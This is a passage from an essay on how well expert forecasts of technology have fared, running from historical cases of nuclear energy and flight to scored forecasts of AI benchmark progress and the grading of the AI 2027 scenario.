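A layperson who asked physicists about nuclear energy in the 1930s would have heard conflicting answers. After Rutherford's speech, the Associated Press collected reactions from American scientists. According to Badash and colleagues, three agreed with him and two disagreed. H. H. Sheldon of New York University refused to believe that the discovery of fundamental principles had ended, and Ernest Lawrence, who was building accelerators at Berkeley, called the problem "purely a matter of marksmanship".

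The wider debate was just as divided. Francis Aston, whose measurements of atomic weights showed how much energy was available, was optimistic in 1922. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote that year that people would inevitably control atomic energy, perhaps soon, perhaps after a century. Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions at his Nobel ceremony in 1935. Robert Millikan and Albert Einstein were among the doubters. It is therefore misleading to say that the experts dismissed atomic energy, and the case doesn't closely resemble one in which a large majority of experts has doubts.

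Some physicists grew more doubtful about nuclear energy as the breakthrough approached. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington wondered whether people would one day learn to release the energy that keeps stars hot, but by 1935 he called its practical use "a dream for idle moments". Niels Bohr said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal appeared. Anyone who took their growing doubt as a sign that the breakthrough was far off would have been badly wrong.

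The Soviet physicist Lev Landau did better. Asked in 1934 whether nuclear energy was science fiction, he said that it seemed so with charged particles, but that a reaction started by neutrons that also released neutrons would be enough. Experimenters in Paris and New York found such a reaction in the spring of 1939, more than three years before the first reactor. Landau had named the right sign, and it gave some warning, although few people could have used it, whereas Yudkowsky argues that the signs sceptics ask for tend to appear only at the very end. Even after fission was discovered, according to Badash and colleagues, nuclear physicists in 1939 thought that if anyone built a weapon, it would be the next generation.

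Optimists also made mistakes. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton asked whether radium would soon light bicycles. In 1933 Arno Brasch of Berlin hoped to power atom-smashing with lightning caught on a Swiss mountain. Neither appears in the usual lists of expert error, because they were too optimistic rather than too sceptical.

### Fermi's ten per cent

The Fermi story comes from Szilard's tape-recorded reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*. Around the end of January 1939, Szilard asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that fission might release neutrons and so lead to bombs. Rabi reported that Fermi had said "Nuts!" When the two men went to ask him why, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" of neutrons and therefore of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi answered, "Well, 10 per cent." Rabi replied that this was not remote "if it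 means that we may die of it".

Fermi knew the subject well. He had thought of the chain reaction independently and had already discussed it at a meeting in Washington. He soon had an answer. On 3 March Szilard and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and found them in an afternoon, and Fermi then borrowed their neutron source and found them too. Fermi and Szilard next became too optimistic. Their further experiments persuaded them that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until the physicist George Placzek visited and showed them why it wouldn't.

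Aird points out that Fermi's 10% estimate may have been well calibrated, and the outcome simply the one case in ten. Suppose instead that Fermi badly underrated such possibilities, and half of those he put at 10% came true. Taken at face value, the outcome favours this second hypothesis by 0.5 to 0.1, or five to one. But hardly anyone would tell the story if the neutrons had failed to appear. If, under either hypothesis, we would hear about some famous physicist who gave 10% to something that then happened, the ratio falls towards one.

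Some of Aird's readers thought that the words mattered more than the number. One argued that a correct forecast that gives people the wrong impression is, in practice, about as bad as an incorrect one. If everyone who privately gives AGI a 10% chance calls it "remote", nobody can learn from experts whether it is close. Aird replied that one can ask for a number, as Rabi did. This is a good answer where surveys exist. The same reader doubted in 2020 that AI experts would give anything near 10%, but when AI Impacts asked researchers three years later, they gave 10% for 2027. The objection still applies to the adjectives that experts use in interviews.

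The reader also argued that it hardly matters whether Fermi said 10% or 0.001%, because he thought a chain reaction probably impossible less than four years before he ran a reactor, and so must have lacked most of the information that would have settled the question. Aird agreed that such forecasting is hard but had been asking how often experts get it wrong. We can't infer that from the difficulty alone, because forecasters who know how little they know can still give sensible probabilities.

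Fermi and Szilard also disagreed about what caution required. Szilard recalled that both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard himself took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Even if they had agreed that the probability was ten per cent, they could still have argued about whether to publish.

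### Wright's fifty years

Wilbur Wright confessed in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France on 5 November 1908 that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years", according to Great Aviation Quotes, a collection of sayings about flight. He added that the error had so shocked him that he had avoided prediction ever since. The remark is known only from this speech, although Time magazine has him saying in 1901 that people would not fly "for a thousand years". The speech is the better authority for the number, but Wright was recalling the remark seven years later, before an audience that was giving him a medal.

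Aird suggests that Wright may have invented the story because it made the achievement more impressive, or misremembered it, or spoken in a moment of frustration. The third explanation fits Wright's 1909 deposition, excerpted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, in which he dated the brothers' serious interest in flight to 1899 and described their "growing belief" that people might learn to fly. If he had really believed in 1901 that flight was fifty years away, he would have had little reason to keep building aircraft. Even if he meant it, he said it to his brother, so it shows little about how far to trust experts' public forecasts.

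Public dismissals would be better evidence. Ord says the list of eminent scientists who thought flight was impossible or decades away is so familiar that it is a cliché, but names none of them. Yudkowsky links to a list that gives no sources. Aird looked up the first and last quotations on it. The first seemed genuine, but Aird found the last only on other pages that used it for inspiration and gave no source. Two quotations are too few to show what share of the list is false, but the result is a reason to check any such remark before relying on it.

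Wright's deposition suggests that disbelief was widespread. He recalled that people had adopted human flight as "the standard of impossibility" and would say of anything hopeless that one might as well try to fly. This figure of speech doesn't show that scientists had studied the problem. It had also been right about powered flight for a long time, and someone who used it in 1750 would not have lived to see it proved wrong.

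### Choosing cases because they failed

Aird objects that people picked these cases because they were errors, and also makes a more speculative point. Ord, Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Stuart Russell all use the same few cases, perhaps because they influenced one another. But if the best-known examples turn out to be unclear, clear ones may be hard to find, which would be weak evidence in the experts' favour. Aird acknowledges not having searched for better examples.

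One reader objected that the average twentieth-century prediction probably has similar flaws, and that a determined critic can always find a reason not to count a failed forecast as serious. This is a real danger, because if we excuse Rutherford because he was talking about accelerators, Fermi because he meant 10% and Wright because he was in a bad mood, we may never count an expert as wrong. The fair remedy is to judge successes just as strictly, so that a scientist who remarked offhand in 1950 that some machine was decades away, and happened to be right, doesn't get credit for a forecast either.

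Another reader argued that even a few cases can be informative, just as weighing one sweet from a packet helps someone who has no idea what sweets weigh. Aird accepted the principle, but it depends on picking the sweet at random. Weighing the heaviest one anybody could find would only give an upper limit on the weight of the others.

Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that at least 2% of important technologies surprised nearly everyone is less weakened by the selection problem. It counts two technologies, aircraft and nuclear weapons, on an assumed list of 100. He thought both might even make the top twenty, which would raise the minimum to 10%. The figure depends heavily on the length of the list, but even 2% is too high to ignore when a surprise could be catastrophic.

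What past mistakes show also depends on what counts as a surprise. The bombing of Hiroshima surprised most of the public, partly because governments had kept the work secret. Aird notes that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons programmes, so people outside the American project expected such a weapon too. A wartime secret is a poor test of whether specialists' published opinions are a good guide. Kokotajlo replied that AI research might also be closed by the time it matters most, in which case only insiders would have advance warning.

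Kokotajlo also suggested a better sample, AI Impacts' list of technological advances that broke sharply with earlier trends. Someone could look up what people at the time had expected of each. Such advances are probably more surprising than most, so the sample would overstate how often experts are wrong. But AI Impacts chose them without regard to what experts had said, which makes the list much more useful than a collection of famous blunders.

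### Grading a whole list

In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how Richard Albright graded the list in 2002. Eight judges with varied scientific backgrounds independently scored each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average score of 2 ("Okay") or lower, which counted as accurate.

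The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected to do far better. They wrote that for each innovation one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, or only that they thought most had a good chance. Muehlhauser prefers the first reading because they made a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have put the items on the main list above 83%. That makes 45% a very poor result. By comparison, when untrained people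 answer general knowledge questions of medium or high difficulty with 90% confidence, they tend to be right 70–80% of the time.

The pass mark may make the forecasts look worse than they were. If seven judges scored a forecast 2, meaning it had come true, and the eighth scored it 3, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail. Some forecasts may therefore have failed even though most judges thought they had come true. Many forecasts were also vague enough for the judges to disagree widely, and Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. But it would take many borderline cases to raise 45% to 90%.

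All of these errors are errors of optimism because the list included only things judged likely to happen, so its predictions could be wrong only if those things didn't happen. The result is a reason to be cautious about confident predictions that a technology will arrive, including predictions that AGI will come soon, but it doesn't directly show how often doubters are wrong.

The 45% hit rate doesn't show how informative the optimism was, because that depends on what share of similar technologies arrive anyway. Suppose that 10% of all the innovations people were proposing in 1967 arrived by 2000 (an invented figure). Being on the list would then have raised an innovation's chance of arriving from 10% to 45%, a likelihood ratio of about 7. If the true base rate was 45%, listed innovations were no more likely to arrive than others. Grades for the 25 "less likely" innovations would help show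 whether Kahn and Wiener could at least tell better prospects from worse ones.

### Why larger collections have taught so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for more studies of this kind for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found a few that graded large collections of forecasts, including Fye and colleagues (2013) and Kott and Perconti (2018). Because Fye and colleagues had been unusually open about their methods, he commissioned a preregistered follow-up on long-range forecasts, Mullins (2018). He concluded that all of these studies were difficult to learn from.

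Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One 1964 forecast in the Mullins collection was that reliable weather forecasts would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they would have to be. Others are precise but hard to check. Someone predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, and the researchers had to guess whether this came true because their sources gave figures for other years.

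Most forecasters also didn't say how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each a 50% chance, and badly overconfident if they gave each 90%. Without those probabilities, we can't tell from overall accuracy whether a forecaster was overconfident.

Forecasters can also score well because the questions are easy. Someone who predicts every day that there will be no tornado will usually be right. The usual safeguard is to compare forecasters with random guessing or with a simple method, such as extending the existing trend. Muehlhauser found that the old exercises rarely allow either comparison, and he isn't convinced by the comparisons with chance that Fye and colleagues and Mullins attempted. A percentage from one of these studies therefore should not be taken as the rate at which experts are right about technology.

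Many of the forecasters had little reason to try hard, since nobody seems to have planned to check their answers. Where one method did better than another, the studies can't show that the method was the cause, because nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random.

These collections also contain few sceptical forecasts, which limits what they can show about scepticism. Of the 13 forecasts that Muehlhauser quotes from the Mullins collection, 12 state that something will happen or give a figure for it. The only negative one is a 1983 prediction that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up a significant number of farms by 2000. He chose the examples to illustrate other points, so the proportion is only suggestive. But people who are paid to forecast usually write about what will happen, so a study of their forecasts will mostly find errors of optimism.

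The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research best avoids these faults. He asked experts questions with fixed answers and dates, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same over ten years. Random guessing would get one in three of those right, which gave a baseline for judging the experts. The results he published in 2005 mostly covered forecasts of up to five years. Accuracy fell towards chance at the longer range, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the way people often cite the research. Tetlock and colleagues published more of the long-range results in 2023. But the questions concerned politics, economics and the spread of existing weapons, and forecasters may find it easier or harder to judge whether anyone will invent something new.

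### Which cells the evidence fills

The famous stories are about technologies that people doubted and that later arrived. Nuclear energy and flight show that such cases exist, but not how many there are. Rutherford's remark is an example only if taken in the broad sense. In the narrow sense, it was a doubt about accelerators, which proved correct.

Albright's study provides some of the data on technologies that experts expected. By the judges' standard, about 45 had arrived and 55 had not. The forecasts all came from two authors who liked bold ideas, so these numbers may not hold for more cautious experts.

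Nuclear fission is one of the technologies that don't fit any of the four cells, because physicists had neither doubted it nor expected it. Badash and colleagues found no sign that anyone before 1938 had speculated about splitting heavy nuclei, although physicists already had the measurements to show that it would release energy. When Bohr heard the explanation, he said that they ought to have seen it before.

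The most serious gap in the record is that it includes hardly any cases in which experts doubted a technology and were right. A few could be added by hand, but nobody has counted them. Counting them would be hard because a technology that fails to arrive has no date of failure and no inventor to recall what the experts used to say. Until someone collects those cases, we can't tell from the historical record whether expert doubt is strong evidence against a technology or almost no evidence at all.

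## How forecasts about AI have turned out

The history of AI, unlike the stories about flight and nuclear energy, includes doubt that proved correct. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of doing any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had dismissed such hopes in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation that compared AI research to alchemy, and his doubt was the better forecast for the rest of the century.

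This doesn't clearly support deferring to experts, because Simon and Minsky were the experts. A layperson who trusted the field's most eminent researchers would have expected human-level machines by 1985.

### Promises with dates

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images, which is one part of a radiologist's job.

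Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it had none. Waymo's driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so it would also have been wrong to conclude from missed deadlines that driverless cars would never work.

Such errors continue. Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* judges "mostly false". The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to 100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of that year, and it didn't. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. None did, but someone who says 60% should expect to be wrong four times in ten, so this miss is much weaker evidence of poor forecasting than Taelin's.

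These are hand-picked failures, like Rutherford's and Wright's. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to be more systematic in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They took a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each to a single year. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, whatever the decade, so these predicted dates moved later as time passed.

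Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet column, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The clustering is still a reason to distrust a forecast of "about twenty years" made without any argument. But the collection includes only people who named a date, so it can't show how accurate sceptics who didn't would have been.

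### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

More recent forecasting errors have mostly underestimated progress. Grey and Segerie (2025) say in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. The best evidence for this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022.

The tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accuracy and for explanations that made others more accurate. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed the questions in separate groups, and later in mixed ones, revising their forecasts as they went. According to *The Returns to Science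 in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

The experts weren't representative of their fields. One reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, which suggests that those who stayed were unusual. Another quoted the report's finding that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that takes the dangers of AI seriously. The experts' forecasts are therefore a poor guide to what the average AI researcher thought in 2022.

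By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and four of those were about AI. Three concerned scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams, from school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

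| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level Olympiad result by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how independent the four outcomes were. If they were fully independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts', a ratio of 65 to 1. But better language models drove all four, so this was closer to one surprise than to four. For the least expected result alone, the Olympiad, the experts gave a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, a ratio of less than 4 to 1. The right ratio is probably nearer this lower figure, which is still a reason to prefer the experts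 on short-range questions about AI.

### Accuracy across all the questions

Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting within their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group failed to beat two simple methods, assuming nothing would change and extending the current trend.

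Predicting "no change" did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Gilbert could have outscored Finley on tornadoes for the same reason. Habitual scepticism also helped on the tournament's clean energy questions, where both groups expected too much progress, but it did badly on AI.

Expert forecasts can also be compared with simply extending the trend. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* had argued that AI experts might forecast well, despite the poor record of experts in politics, because long-run progress in many technologies is quite regular and experts could exploit that regularity. The tournament suggests that most of them didn't exploit it enough. A layperson who wants to predict next year's score on a benchmark may therefore do better by extending the trend than by asking a single expert. There is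 no comparable trend to extend for AGI, because there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance that remains.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average performer and one who beats 84% of the group. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. So when experts disagree, the median of a large group is a better guide than a single prominent expert, though the group's forecasts can still err in the same direction, as they did on AI.

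The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust, but they found almost no correlation between that accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe or extinction by 2100. This could mean that short-range skill is irrelevant to long-range questions. It could also be because the forecasters made similar short-range predictions. According to a passage from the report quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, so they would be about equally accurate on those whichever group was right about the distant future.

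### Steinhardt's contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group created the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, started scoring AI forecasts a year before the tournament. In August 2021 he paid the forecasting platform Hypermind to run a contest on four benchmarks, with a $5,000 prize pool for each. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares the forecasts with the best scores as of 30 June 2022.

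The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH, up from the best system's 6.9% in 2021, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the result was 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Systems also did somewhat better than expected at classifying short videos. They did somewhat worse than expected at recognising images altered to fool them, which suggests that forecasters don't underestimate AI in every area.

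The MATH figure is partly due to luck. Google's Minerva system raised the record from about 7% to 50.3%, and Google published it on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too optimistic. The longer forecast is fairer evidence because it doesn't depend on a single day. The contestants had expected the score to pass 50% in 2025, three years later than it did. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 score. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above the level Minerva reached in 2022.

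Steinhardt suspects that the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse. He himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly bold, and at least one person told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because no one had asked researchers to register forecasts in advance.

The specialists did better the next year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, which is about what a well-calibrated forecaster would hope for. He ranked the public site Metaculus level with himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The tournament had asked about 2024, so he judged its participants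 against Metaculus's updated forecast, but later results also put the AI experts ahead of the superforecasters.

Steinhardt attributes the experts' improvement to how their opinions were gathered. The opinions that had looked so poor in 2022 came from hallway conversations, whereas those that did well were numerical forecasts with a small reward for accuracy. An AI researcher's offhand remark that AGI is decades away may therefore deserve less weight than the same person's considered forecast. Private information also helps. One commenter who had entered both contests withdrew from the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

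### Newer forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, whose AGI dates appear in the survey results above, also makes forecasts that can be checked against results. In November and December 2025, panelists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

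A reader pointed out that the test was small. GPT-5.2 had solved 5 of its 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, but between them they had solved three different problems, so AI as a whole had gone from three to five. With so few problems, the standard error on a score of 33% is about 12 percentage points. The forecast was certainly too low, because the question asked for the best score and a lucky run counts. But the best single model's jump from one problem to five (7% to 33%) is much less reliable as a measure of how much AI had improved in those weeks.

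In April and May 2026 the panel forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the predictions, with more than seven months to go. The final figure can't be lower, so the forecasts look likely to prove too low, though the year-end result isn't yet known.

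The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This result falls short of beating superforecasters and relies on human forecasts made in 2024, but it looks early even compared with the superforecasters' median.

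Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the predictions that 421 people made at the start of 2025 in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were far from the mainstream view.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
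|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
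| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters were roughly right about the benchmarks, with one clear overestimate and one clear underestimate. They underestimated revenue by almost half, although the survey had given them an outdated starting figure. Revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year from a more accurate baseline of about $6.4 billion, whereas many had assumed it would double or triple.

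Forecasts can look too conservative within months, even when the forecaster has a good record. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published new predictions in January 2026. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she says her forecast for task length already seemed clearly too conservative by early March. She also came to believe that AI had refuted her prediction that it wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year, but decided on closer inspection that the case was ambiguous.

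### Grading AI 2027

The best-known forecast of rapid progress is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland said on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timing was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate when they began writing, so it is fair to treat it as a forecast as well as a story.

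The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, twelve months of predicted progress would take about eighteen months. In July 2026 the project raised its estimate to about 75%.

The single figure covers predictions that varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Growth in task length was either on schedule or a third too slow, depending on whether one compares it with the model's central path or with a graph originally published with an error.

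One of the lowest grades was for the forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project explains that it set its estimate for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which software developers took longer when they could use AI tools. One of the graders wrote on the blog Second Thoughts that the low grade mostly reflects the revision of that starting estimate.

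The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. The project averaged within categories first, because 7 of its 15 predictions concerned computing power, and got 65%. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. The project's authors also graded their own work, although they published the individual results for others to check.

In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario called "What 2026 Looks Like", and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did so in 2022, and the flood of AI-generated propaganda he predicted did not appear. This favourable assessment comes from a co-author of AI 2027, and one remembered scenario out of the many that people wrote in 2021 is weak evidence about scenarios in general.

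A detailed inside view can also be too cautious. In 2020 Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how much computing power it might need. In a review quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander found that the model was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243, so this error alone could put the forecast far off even if the rest of the model was sound.

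In 2025, AI progressed more slowly than the boldest forecasters expected but, on most measured tasks, faster than mainstream forecasters expected. The AI 2027 forecasters responded roughly as they should have, moving their expected dates later during 2025 and then, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), slightly earlier.

### From benchmarks to AGI

Experts have underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks, but this does not by itself show that AGI will probably arrive sooner than they expect. Dreyfus mocked the weakness of chess programs, and in 1967 one of them, Mac Hack, beat him. Although he had been too pessimistic about chess, he was right that human-level machines would not arrive within twenty years.

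Progress on benchmarks can outpace progress towards AGI because of how benchmarks are built and used. The people who build them need problems with answers they can check, preferably automatically, and hard enough to be interesting but not so hard that every system scores zero for years. AI companies can then train their models on similar problems. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench are clean and give quick feedback, unlike research on a codebase with millions of lines, so a good score doesn't imply that AI can automate AI research. AGI, as defined here, requires nearly all cognitive work, including work that nobody has found a way to score, so its arrival will depend on whichever part of that work takes AI longest to master.

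The best reply is that sceptics can't call these tests easy now if they called them hard before. Someone thought the MATH benchmark was so far out of reach as to be pointless, and superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold. Sceptics concede little if they grant only that AI can do what it has already done. The organisers also chose these questions in 2021 and 2022, before anyone knew the answers, so the questions were not picked because the forecasts failed, as the mistaken predictions about flight were.

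How much a sceptic should revise their forecast after the surprising Olympiad result depends on why they expected AGI to be late. Someone who thought language models could never manage many-step mathematical reasoning was wrong and should revise it substantially, but the medal is little evidence against the view that models are unreliable in long, messy work. Epoch AI describes a crucial difference of this kind between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Erdil need not expect slower progress on benchmarks than Lifland does, because he thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to AGI.

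What sceptics said before a result also matters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that many of the superforecasters who predicted an early win for AI on ForecastBench also said it wouldn't mean much, because many questions were about data-rich subjects such as weather and sport. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in that interpretation, but the forecasters gave their reasons before AI matched them, so they can't fairly be accused of changing their standards afterwards.

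An example with invented numbers shows how much of the error might carry over. Suppose someone expects AI to need 10 years to master everything that benchmarks measure, and then another 15 to become reliable and able to learn on the job. If the first stage takes half as long as expected, AGI arrives in 20 years instead of 25. If the two stages instead happen side by side and the second takes 25 years, AGI still arrives in 25 years, however fast benchmark progress is. The whole forecast halves to 12 or 13 years only if a shared cause, such as better training methods, speeds up both stages equally.

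The scored forecasts do little to settle which of these is right. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The group with later dates was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Experts can also dispute what an agreed measurement means. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) says that they disagree considerably about what tests of AI's research ability imply for the wider world.

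Real-world measures are less open to the objection that they were designed to be solvable, and their results are mixed. AI revenue exceeded even enthusiasts' forecasts, which is evidence against the view that AI is good only at tests, although a product can earn a lot without being close to AGI. AI's effect on the speed of research was smaller than AI 2027 predicted.

The tournament included one question about AGI itself, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by nine to one. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to one, because both groups thought that outcome was more likely.

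## Choosing the cases to compare with

Anyone who takes the outside view of AGI has to take a base rate from other cases, because no system exists that most people accept as AGI. Forecasters have used doubted inventions, failed prophecies, research programmes and the industrial revolution, which lead to very different estimates.

### Where the method works

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he put together in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers were all between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked one member, Seymour Fox, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven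 to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished eight years later, and the education ministry never used the curriculum.

Fox had also written down an estimate of about two years. He knew how other teams had done but hadn't connected that with his own project until Kahneman asked. Once he did, he needed very little judgement to make a good forecast, because many teams had attempted nearly the same task and he knew how their projects had ended, including the failures.

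*The outside view isn't magic* distinguishes two errors that such a comparison can reveal. The plan may leave something out, in which case similar projects will have taken longer than it implies, or the planners may be biased, in which case people's first estimates will regularly have been too short. People who face the same situation repeatedly tend to correct the first error as they refine their models, but the second tends to persist. Neither check is available for AGI, because there are no completed AGI projects to compare with.

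### One case, many classes

The problem would remain even with excellent data. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will live to 75, and that 60% of smokers her age do, while 90% of runners do. Even if both rates are accurate, the insurer can't tell from them which to use for her.

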